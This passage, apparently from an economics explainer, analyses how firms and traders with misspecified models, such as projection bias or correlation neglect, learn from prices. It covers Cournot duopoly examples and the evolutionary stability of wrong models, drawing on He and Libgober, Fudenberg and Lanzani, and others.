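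inferred r = true r × (aᵢ + aⱼψ(true κ)) / (aᵢ + aⱼψ(believed κ)).

This gives 0.85. The firm now thinks that it can expand without driving the price down much, and its best reply rises to 0.227.

A firm with correlation neglect makes the opposite inference. It expects the rival to produce only 0.109 after a signal of 1, so if r were 1, it would expect an average price of 0.336. The price actually averages 0.328, so the firm infers that r is 1.05 and cuts its own response to 0.216.

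The table gives the replies to a rival who plays 0.218 and adds the extreme case of a firm that thinks both firms always receive the same signal.

| Believed κ | Reply if the firm knows r | r inferred from prices | Reply after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.223 | 1.05 | 0.216 |
| 0.3 (correct) | 0.218 | 1 | 0.218 |
| 0.6 | 0.204 | 0.85 | 0.227 |
| 1 | 0.195 | 0.79 | 0.231 |

Correlation neglect has the smaller effect in this example because the true κ is already low. It can push ψ no lower than 0.5, from a true value of 0.578, while projection can raise ψ to 1.

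These are first-round replies, before the firms reach equilibrium. Once the firm changes its output, prices change, and so does its estimate of r, and its rival will also want to respond. If the rival has correct beliefs and both firms keep adjusting, the firm that believes κ is 0.6 settles at 0.227 and its rival at 0.217, while the firm that believes κ is 0 settles at 0.216 and its rival at 0.219. The later rounds therefore change output very little here. The projecting firm's estimate of r rises slightly, to 0.86, because as the firm expands, its own output, which it does not misjudge, becomes a larger part of the total.

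Mistaken learning from prices can reinforce itself much more strongly in financial markets. Bastianello and Fontanier, in *Expectations and Learning from Prices* (2025), consider traders who learn from prices without realising that other traders do the same. This mistake resembles that of the naive followers who took imitation for independent judgement, and it makes the traders overreact.

### Why learning outweighs the direct effect

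The two effects are opposite because the firm uses its mistaken belief about its rival twice. When it plans its own output, overestimating its rival's output leads it to produce less. When it looks back at prices, the same overestimate makes them seem surprisingly high, which leads it to produce more. It is less obvious why the second effect should be larger.

A firm gains from producing more until the price it expects equals the cost of one more unit plus what it loses because the extra unit lowers the price of everything it sells. In this model the marginal cost is q and the loss is rq/2, so

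q = expected price / (1 + r/2).

The firm thus needs to know what price to expect and how much its own output will move that price. If it knows r, its mistake about the rival distorts only its expected price. If it learns r, it chooses the value that makes its expected price correct, which removes this direct effect. But that value is wrong, so the firm misjudges how much its own output moves the price. The projecting firm thinks each extra unit lowers the price by about 0.43, when the true figure is 0.5, so it produces too much.

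Putting the correct average price into this condition gives the firm's output rule once its beliefs have settled:

aᵢ = (g − rψ(true κ)aⱼ/2) / (1 + (r + r̂)/2),

where r is the true value and r̂ is the firm's estimate. The believed κ appears only through r̂. Whenever projection makes r̂ too low, the firm responds to its signal more strongly than it should, and whenever correlation neglect makes r̂ too high, it responds too weakly. The result therefore doesn't depend on the particular numbers in the table.

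Learning need not reverse the effect of an error, as a simpler duopoly in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* shows. He and Libgober assume that the firms have no private signals, that the price is β − r(q₁ + q₂) plus noise, and that each unit costs c to make. One firm is certain of a wrong slope r and estimates the intercept β. Suppose that β exceeds c by 12 and the true slope is 1, so two correct firms would each produce 4. A firm that knows β but thinks the slope is 0.5 would produce 10 if its rival produced 4. If it instead has to infer β from prices when both firms produce 4, it underestimates β by 4 and responds by producing 6.

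In that case, learning reduces the firm's overproduction but does not turn it into underproduction. In both games, the free parameter corrects the firm's price forecast, but the firm is still wrong about how much its own output moves the price. This mistaken belief is the firm's original error in the simpler game, while in the game with private signals the firm has no fixed belief at first and learns a wrong one.

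### An error that prices cannot reveal

A firm that learns r sees no sign that its model is wrong. It predicts the average price exactly, given its signal. He and Libgober also let the firm estimate the variance of the random noise in the price, so it can match the spread of prices as well as their average.

It needs this second free parameter. When demand is higher than one firm's signal suggests, the other firm has often received a higher signal and produces more, which dampens the rise in price. A projecting firm thinks its rival knows little that it doesn't know itself, so it expects less dampening and more volatile prices. When prices turn out steadier than it expected, it underestimates the variance of the random noise, by about 0.05 in the example where both firms play 0.218. He and Libgober's results therefore require prices to be volatile enough, because if the true variance were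 below 0.05, the firm would need a negative estimate to fit the data. The estimate doesn't affect how much the firm produces, because its profit rises in proportion to the price, so its expected profit depends only on the average price.

By contrast, a projecting firm that knows r keeps making mistakes that it could in principle detect. After a signal of 1, it plays 0.204 and expects an average price of 0.306, but the average is 0.335. Under Ba's rule, people switch models once a rival model fits much better, so this firm could eventually give up its belief about κ, while the firm that learned r would have no reason to.

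If the noise in the price has a variance of one and the firm observes one price a day, the Bayes factor in favour of the correct κ would typically take about 11,000 days to reach 1,000. The firm also learns slowly about r. It needs almost 800 days of prices before the standard deviation of its estimate falls to 0.15, about the size of its eventual error. He and Libgober's results describe beliefs that have already settled, and a real market might change before then.

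### What the result depends on

The reversal occurs only if the firm can change its mind about r but not about κ. If it were certain of both, only the direct effect would remain. If it were uncertain about both, it could not work out their values from prices. As long as neither firm changes its output rule, a κ of 0.3 with an r of 1 predicts exactly the same prices as a κ of 0.6 with an r of 0.85 and slightly less noise. A firm that gave the true κ a probability of 1% would therefore stay close to 1%, however long it watched prices. By contrast, the newspaper reader with a 1% doubt about her sources could correct herself after two false alarms because her two hypotheses made different predictions.

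Even a firm with an open mind about κ would therefore not detect the error in the steady state. Dogmatism about κ makes the firm's conclusions definite, whereas an open-minded firm could end up with any of a range of beliefs, depending on its prior.

The firm could separate the two hypotheses by adding a random amount to its output each day, regardless of its signal. The price would fall by 0.5 for each extra unit, whatever the rival knew. An open-minded firm would learn from this experiment that r is 1, and could then work out κ from its other prices. A firm that remained certain that κ is 0.6 would infer an r of 1 from the experiment but 0.85 from the link between its signals and prices, and would have to settle on a compromise. But neither firm has an obvious reason to experiment, since its present estimate already predicts prices perfectly.

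The assumption that firms know each other's output rules is just as important. If the projecting firm instead knows r and has to infer the rival's rule from prices, it still expects the rival's signal to be too close to its own, but it can now attribute the high prices to the rival responding weakly to its signals. It infers that the rival plays 0.149, when the true figure is 0.218. Multiplied by the exaggerated ψ of 0.846, this gives exactly the right forecast of the rival's output. The firm then chooses 0.218 itself, as it would with correct beliefs, so the bias does no harm.

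He and Libgober suggest that a firm's rule could be a manufacturing process that adjusts output automatically to each day's information, and that rivals learn something about how it works. This is reasonable as long as the firm doesn't also see the rival's daily output. If it did, it could divide that output by 0.218 to recover the rival's signal and compare it with its own. The two signals would be much less alike than a κ of 0.6 implies. The model therefore suits a market in which firms know each other's methods well but see only the price each day, which may be unusual.

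In the equilibrium described above, the rival knows how strongly the biased firm responds to its signals and adjusts its own output accordingly, although it need not understand why the firm responds that way. Murooka and Yamamoto (2023), in *Misspecified Bayesian Learning by Strategic Players*, whose applications include this kind of quantity competition, find that a player's bias can have opposite effects on her actions and payoffs depending on whether her opponent is aware of it.

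A less obvious assumption is that demand averages zero and the firms know this. Suppose demand instead averaged 3 with the same variance, so that it was rarely negative. Two correct firms would each produce 1.2 on an average day and sell at an average price of 1.8. A projecting firm would correctly predict its rival's average output, because κ affects only how it expects that output to vary with its own signal. It would therefore learn from the average price that r is close to 1. Fitting both kinds of evidence, it would estimate r at about 0.99 and respond to its signals with a multiple of 0.205, almost the same as the 0.204 it would choose if it knew r. The direct effect would therefore prevail.

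The learning channel would be strong again if the firm also had to estimate normal demand. Suppose its signals showed only whether the day's demand was above or below normal. The firm could then explain the average price by supposing that normal demand was about 2.8, and would again infer an r of 0.85. This assumption seems more natural for a firm entering an unfamiliar market. A firm that had reliable figures for normal demand, or had seen the price change when its rival closed for repairs, would have a much better idea of r. Projection would then make it respond too little to good news.

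## Which errors survive when payoffs decide

A firm that misjudges its rival's information may never discover its error from prices, but the error still affects its profits. Evolutionary models in economics compare the earnings of people who hold a wrong model with those of people who hold a correct one. They assume that a model spreads when its holders earn more, because others imitate them or parents teach it to their children. Newcomers adopt the model but not the estimates made with it, so they interpret the data for themselves.

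He and Libgober compare a resident model, which almost everyone holds, with an entrant model that a small group holds. The resident model is evolutionarily stable against the entrant if its holders earn at least as much as the entrant's holders in every steady state, and fragile if they earn less in every steady state.

### One person facing nature

When nobody's earnings depend on what others do, a person whose model contains the truth, and whose data reveal it, eventually takes the best action, and no other model can improve on that. Accordingly, He and Libgober find that no rival model can make the correct one fragile in such settings.

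However, workers may not learn the truth from the data. The open-minded worker who stopped experimenting could settle on an effort of 1.5, which earns her 1.875 per period. The underconfident worker, who is certain of a false intercept, settles on 2.32 and earns about 1.95, so her wrong model would spread at the expense of the correct one.

Two models can also eventually lead to the same action but at different speeds. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2024) compare misspecified learners by an index of learning efficiency, which measures how fast their beliefs approach the truth. Suppose a reader wants to know which of two equally likely states is true. Every day she sees one agency's report in two newspapers and another agency's report in a third. The agencies' errors are independent and equally large, so she should weight the agencies equally, but if she neglects the correlation she gives the first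 agency twice the weight of the second. With normally distributed errors, she then needs 11% more days to become as reliable as a reader who weights them correctly, though the loss in her payoff shrinks as time passes. If all her sources were equally correlated with each other, she would still weight them correctly and learn just as fast as that reader.

### Better fit, worse action

Fudenberg and Lanzani study what happens when a few people widen a wrong model. Each generation estimates its models from the previous generation's actions and results, so the first people with the wider model learn from data that the old model's holders produced. The wider model spreads if it leads to better actions, but if it leads to worse ones, its holders die out and behaviour can return to what it was.

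A wider model can fit the data better and still lead to worse actions, as the seller who switches between $2 and $10 shows. In Fudenberg and Lanzani's version, sellers are certain that demand at a price of zero is at most 40 units and falls by at most 3⅓ units per dollar, when the true figures are 42 and 4. In one steady state, they charge $10 one time in 36 and $2 otherwise, and their revenue averages $66.67. Suppose a few sellers now allow for demand of up to 41 units at a price of zero, but keep their limit on the slope. Their best estimate of demand at that price rises to about 40.5. This fits the data better because nearly all the data come from sales at $2, where demand was higher than the old model could explain. But with the old slope, the new estimate implies sales of about 7 units at $10, when the true figure is 2, so these sellers always charge $10 and earn $20.

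In other steady states, sellers charge $10 up to an eighth of the time. Fudenberg and Lanzani find that the states where they charge it more than about 3% of the time don't survive a slight widening of the model. In those states, the main thing left to explain is how sharply sales fall at the high price, so sellers with the wider model revise the slope and choose $2, the best price.

Widening a model cannot improve its fit if it already predicts exactly what people see. The overconfident worker's model does this at an effort of 1.5, so it would survive the introduction of a wider model even though it costs her money. Fudenberg and Lanzani prove that widening a model to include the truth will dislodge the old behaviour unless people were already acting optimally or predicting their observations correctly.

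They also ask what happens when people stop assuming that two things are independent. Their example is a buyer like the car dealer, who thinks the price an owner will accept for a car is unrelated to its quality. Suppose owners value their cars at $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000, with probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, and each car is worth $3,100 more to the dealer. Her best offer is $3,000, which earns an average of $2,267 per owner. If she neglects the correlation, she settles on $2,000 and earns $1,900. Dealers like her never buy the best cars, so a dealer who gives up the independence assumption has no data showing that these cars are better. She may keep offering $2,000, and correlation neglect can persist.

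Now suppose half the dealers can resell each car for $1,000 more than before and the other half for $1,000 less. Dealers with the higher resale value offer $3,000 even if they neglect the correlation, so the shared records include the best cars. A dealer with the lower resale value who drops the assumption can learn from these records that a higher offer would bring her better cars. She raises her offer to $3,000 and earns $1,267 per owner instead of $1,233, so her model spreads. Fudenberg and Lanzani conclude that correlation neglect is more likely to last in a closed group whose members all want the same thing.

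A model can also displace the old behaviour even when the people who believe the model do badly. Fudenberg and Lanzani give the example of thalidomide, which already worked for insomnia. Doctors noticed a similarity between insomnia and morning sickness, and began to prescribe the drug for morning sickness too. It severely harmed unborn children. But the disaster also showed that thalidomide blocks the growth of blood vessels, and doctors later used it successfully against myeloma, a cancer, without having to accept the reasoning that had led to its use in pregnancy.

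### When a mistake changes what rivals do

In a game, a person's mistake can also change how others act towards her. In the earlier example of two firms without private signals, the price exceeds unit cost by 12 minus total output. Two correct firms each produce 4 and earn 16. Now suppose one firm learns the intercept of demand from prices but is certain that each extra unit of output lowers the price by 0.5, when it actually lowers it by 1. Against a correct rival, this firm produces 6, and the rival's best response is to cut output to 3. The mistaken firm then earns 18 and the rival 9.

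An output of 6 is also the Stackelberg strategy, which is what a correct firm would choose if it could commit before its rival moved. When both firms choose at once, a correct firm can't credibly threaten to produce 6, because its rival knows it would rather produce less. The mistaken firm doesn't need to make a threat, because it believes 6 is best.

The mistaken model can spread for this reason, although it lowers every firm's earnings. Once all firms hold it, each produces 4.8 and earns 11.52 instead of 16. A lone firm with the correct model would earn only 10.24 among them, so payoffs would not bring the correct model back.

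### Which bias wins in the duopoly

In the duopoly with private signals, projection bias makes a firm more aggressive if it has to learn *r*, the effect of supply on price, and less aggressive if it knows *r*, while correlation neglect has the opposite effects.

He and Libgober first let firms meet at random, so a rare entrant almost always faces firms with the correct model. If firms learn *r*, a small amount of projection bias earns more than the correct model, and a small amount of correlation neglect earns less. They then let firms meet only others with the same model. Aggression now hurts both firms in a match, because each already produces more than would maximise their joint profit. Correlation neglect restrains both firms, and He and Libgober prove that any amount of it earns more than the correct model.

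The table applies their formulas to the earlier numerical case, in which the true κ is 0.3 and the true *r* is 1. The firm with correlation neglect believes κ is 0, and the firm with projection bias believes it is 0.6. Each figure compares the firm's profit with what correct firms earn against each other.

| Firm | Meets correct firms | Meets its own kind |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation neglect, learns *r* | −0.07% | +0.31% |
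| Projection bias, learns *r* | +0.02% | −1.09% |
| Correlation neglect, knows *r* | +0.04% | −0.54% |
| Projection bias, knows *r* | −0.75% | +1.20% |

If firms know *r*, every sign reverses. He and Libgober's general result is only that the correct model is then stable against slight projection bias under random matching, and against correlation neglect when firms meet only their own kind.

A firm can also project too much. In this example, projection bias raises a firm's profit under random matching only if the value it believes κ takes is below about 0.66. The gain is largest at about 0.47, where the firm earns 0.045% more than an unbiased firm. Above about 0.66, the firm loses more from overproducing than it gains from its rival producing less.

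Shared mistakes can restrain competition in prices as well as in quantities. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) considers firms that estimate demand from their own prices without accounting for their rivals' prices. When all prices tend to rise together, a firm that raises its price loses few customers, because its rivals have become more expensive too. The firm concludes that customers care little about price and charges more than its best response. If its price were uncorrelated with its rivals' prices, leaving them out would not cause this error.

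In that case the firms have the wrong model, but firms might also prefer to keep a wrong model. Berman and Heller (2021), in *Naive Analytics Equilibrium*, model each firm's sophistication in analysing data as a best response to that of the other firms. In equilibrium, the firms underestimate how sensitive customers are to price and set prices too high, but no firm can gain if it alone improves its analysis.

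### When an entrant has to learn

If the game never changes, an entrant can beat a resident with a correct model without learning anything, as long as it is certain of a belief that makes the Stackelberg strategy look best. But a belief that produces the right amount of aggression in one market may be badly wrong in another.

Suppose price does not respond to supply in some markets (*r* is 0) and responds strongly in others (*r* is 3). A firm that knows κ but is certain that *r* is always 1 earns about 42% less than a correct firm in the first kind of market and makes a loss in the second. A firm with slight projection bias that learns *r* will infer 0 in the first kind and do as well as a correct firm. In the second, it will infer slightly less than 3 and do better than a correct firm. He and Libgober prove that *r* can vary so that no firm with fixed beliefs about both *r* and κ can invade,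 while a firm with some projection bias that learns *r* still can.

Their 2025 paper, *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, extends this to other games. Suppose players with the correct model earn less than the Stackelberg payoff in at least one of the games they might be playing. If there are finitely many strategies and players can tell the games apart from the data, players who learn within some wrong model can invade. He and Libgober construct such a model, whose holders think the outcome depends only on their own action (an illusion of control). For each possible game, the model includes a hypothesis that predicts the results they would get if the other player always made a best response. They learn from the data which hypothesis matches their game, then play that game's Stackelberg strategy.

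The theorem also gives a condition under which entrants with fixed beliefs fail. Each fixed way of responding to opponents yields a set of earnings against correct players, one for each game, assuming the worst steady state. If no such set, and no weighted average of several, is at least as good as the correct players' earnings in every game, then there are frequencies of the games at which fixed beliefs cannot make the correct model fragile. In He and Libgober's numerical example, two games are equally likely. Correct players earn 0.3 in one and 0.4 in the other, an average of 0.35. If an entrant with fixed beliefs has any steady state, it has one in which it averages at most 0.325. The entrant with an illusion of control earns 0.3 and 0.5, an average of 0.4.

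### Weak when rare, strong when common

Learning can also make an error's success depend on how many people share it. He and Libgober call one form of this "stability reversal". When the resident model is dominant, its holders do better than entrants against each kind of opponent, but when the entrants' model is dominant, the entrants earn more on average. This cannot happen if both groups have fixed beliefs, because then how each group responds does not depend on which model is more common.

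Their example is a game in which two people each invest 1 or 2 units. Each unit returns the sum of both investments, plus noise, and the second unit costs its investor 5.5 (a figure that meets their conditions). They earn 2 each if both invest 1, and 2.5 each if both invest 2. If they choose differently, the one who invests 1 earns 3 and the other earns 0.5. Investing 1 is therefore always better for each person, although both would earn more if both invested 2 than if both invested 1.

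Correct players know all this and invest 1. Entrants think the return on each unit is *b* times total investment, minus 6, and estimate *b* from their results. When entrants are rare, they nearly always meet correct players. They invest 2 against the correct player's 1 and see a return of 3 per unit, which fits their model only if *b* is 3. They therefore believe that investing 2 is best against any opponent. They earn 0.5 against correct players, who earn 2 against each other. Correct players also do better against entrants, earning 3 where another entrant would earn 2.5.

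When nearly everyone is an entrant, entrants mostly see both sides invest 2 and get a return of 4, so they infer that *b* is 2.5. Investing 2 still looks best against another entrant, but no longer against a correct player. Entrants then earn 2.5 against each other, while correct players earn only 2 against them. If the noise is normally distributed, this favourable steady state exists once entrants make up more than about 43% of the population. Payoffs alone would not raise a small group of entrants to that share, but migration or a fashion for their way of thinking might.

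More frequent contact between people who share an error does not always help them either. In another of He and Libgober's examples, the error is an advantage only if these people meet each other often enough to cooperate, but still meet enough correct players to keep the false belief that makes them cooperate. Meeting correct players lowers their payoffs but produces the evidence that supports their belief.

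### Whether rivals can recognise the mistaken

In all these games, people can tell which group an opponent belongs to. Otherwise, a projecting firm would be aggressive but its rival would not know to back down. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied the evolution of preferences when people recognise an opponent's type only some of the time. If people never recognise types, correct and mistaken players face the same mixture of opponents. In a single game, someone who knows the game and how others play then chooses a best response, so no entrant can earn more.

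He and Libgober acknowledge this but expect their main insights to hold if people recognise each other often enough. In the duopoly example, a firm that believes κ is 0.6 gains from its error only if rivals recognise the firm at least 87% of the time. Smaller errors can raise profit with less recognition, but by a smaller amount. If rivals recognise the firm half the time, the most profitable error raises its profit by about 0.01%.

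Recognition is more plausible in some markets than in others. He and Libgober mention hedge funds, which advertise whether they trade on economic fundamentals or on patterns in past prices. A rival can know a fund's method without being able to use it. A firm's belief about the correlation between two private estimates is much harder to observe, although a rival needs to know only how strongly the firm responds to news, not why.

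For competition to make a bias common, higher payoffs must also make the biased model spread. If each model's share grows in proportion to its holders' profits, the mistaken firm that earns 18 instead of 16 doubles its share in about six generations while it is rare. The projecting firm, whose advantage is only 0.02%, needs more than 3,000 generations. Imitators would have to notice that advantage among ordinary fluctuations in profit and trace it to the way the firm interprets prices. The duopoly results show that a bias can survive competition, but they are weak evidence that competition made it common.

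He and Libgober also assume that the number of people holding each model changes much more slowly than people learn. This is reasonable for an advantage of 0.02%, but less reasonable for a market if firms enter and leave within a few years, since the firm in the earlier example needed almost 800 days of prices to estimate *r* reasonably well.

### Traders who bet against each other

Financial markets reward accuracy more directly than a duopoly does, because a small trader's mistaken beliefs cannot make others back down. Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley (2006) gave conditions under which traders with more accurate beliefs eventually hold all the wealth.

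The reader who saw the same dispatch in three newspapers, from a source prone to false alarms, would do badly in such a market. She thinks the factory has a 94% chance of closing, but the chance is 50%. Suppose she and a trader with correct beliefs each divide their wealth between bets on closing and on staying open in proportion to their beliefs, as traders with logarithmic utility do. Her wealth relative to the other trader's rises by 88% if the factory closes and falls by 88% if it stays open. Over many such bets, her relative wealth shrinks at a compound rate of slightly more than half per bet.

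When traders bet this way, each trader's share of total wealth changes exactly as Bayes' rule would change the probability assigned to her belief. So if no trader's belief is correct, the trader whose belief fits the data best ends up with nearly all the wealth, just as a Bayesian ends up nearly certain of the best-fitting hypothesis.

But when the truth lies outside a trader's model, Bayes' rule may not be the best way to learn from that model. Massari (2020) asked whether underreaction to news might be a robust response to a wrong model. A Bayesian who keeps switching between a 25% and a 75% chance of heads for a fair coin would lose about 13% of her relative wealth per flip to someone who knows the coin is fair. A conservative learner, who underreacts to news, would stop losing once her predictions from the same two hypotheses became correct.

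Massari and Newton (2022), in *Rational beliefs when the truth is not an option*, criticise Berk–Nash-type equilibria because such equilibria generally maximise neither the fit nor the payoff that a person could achieve with her model. They propose a learning goal based directly on fit and payoff, which, with suitable parameters, selects the models that evolution favours.
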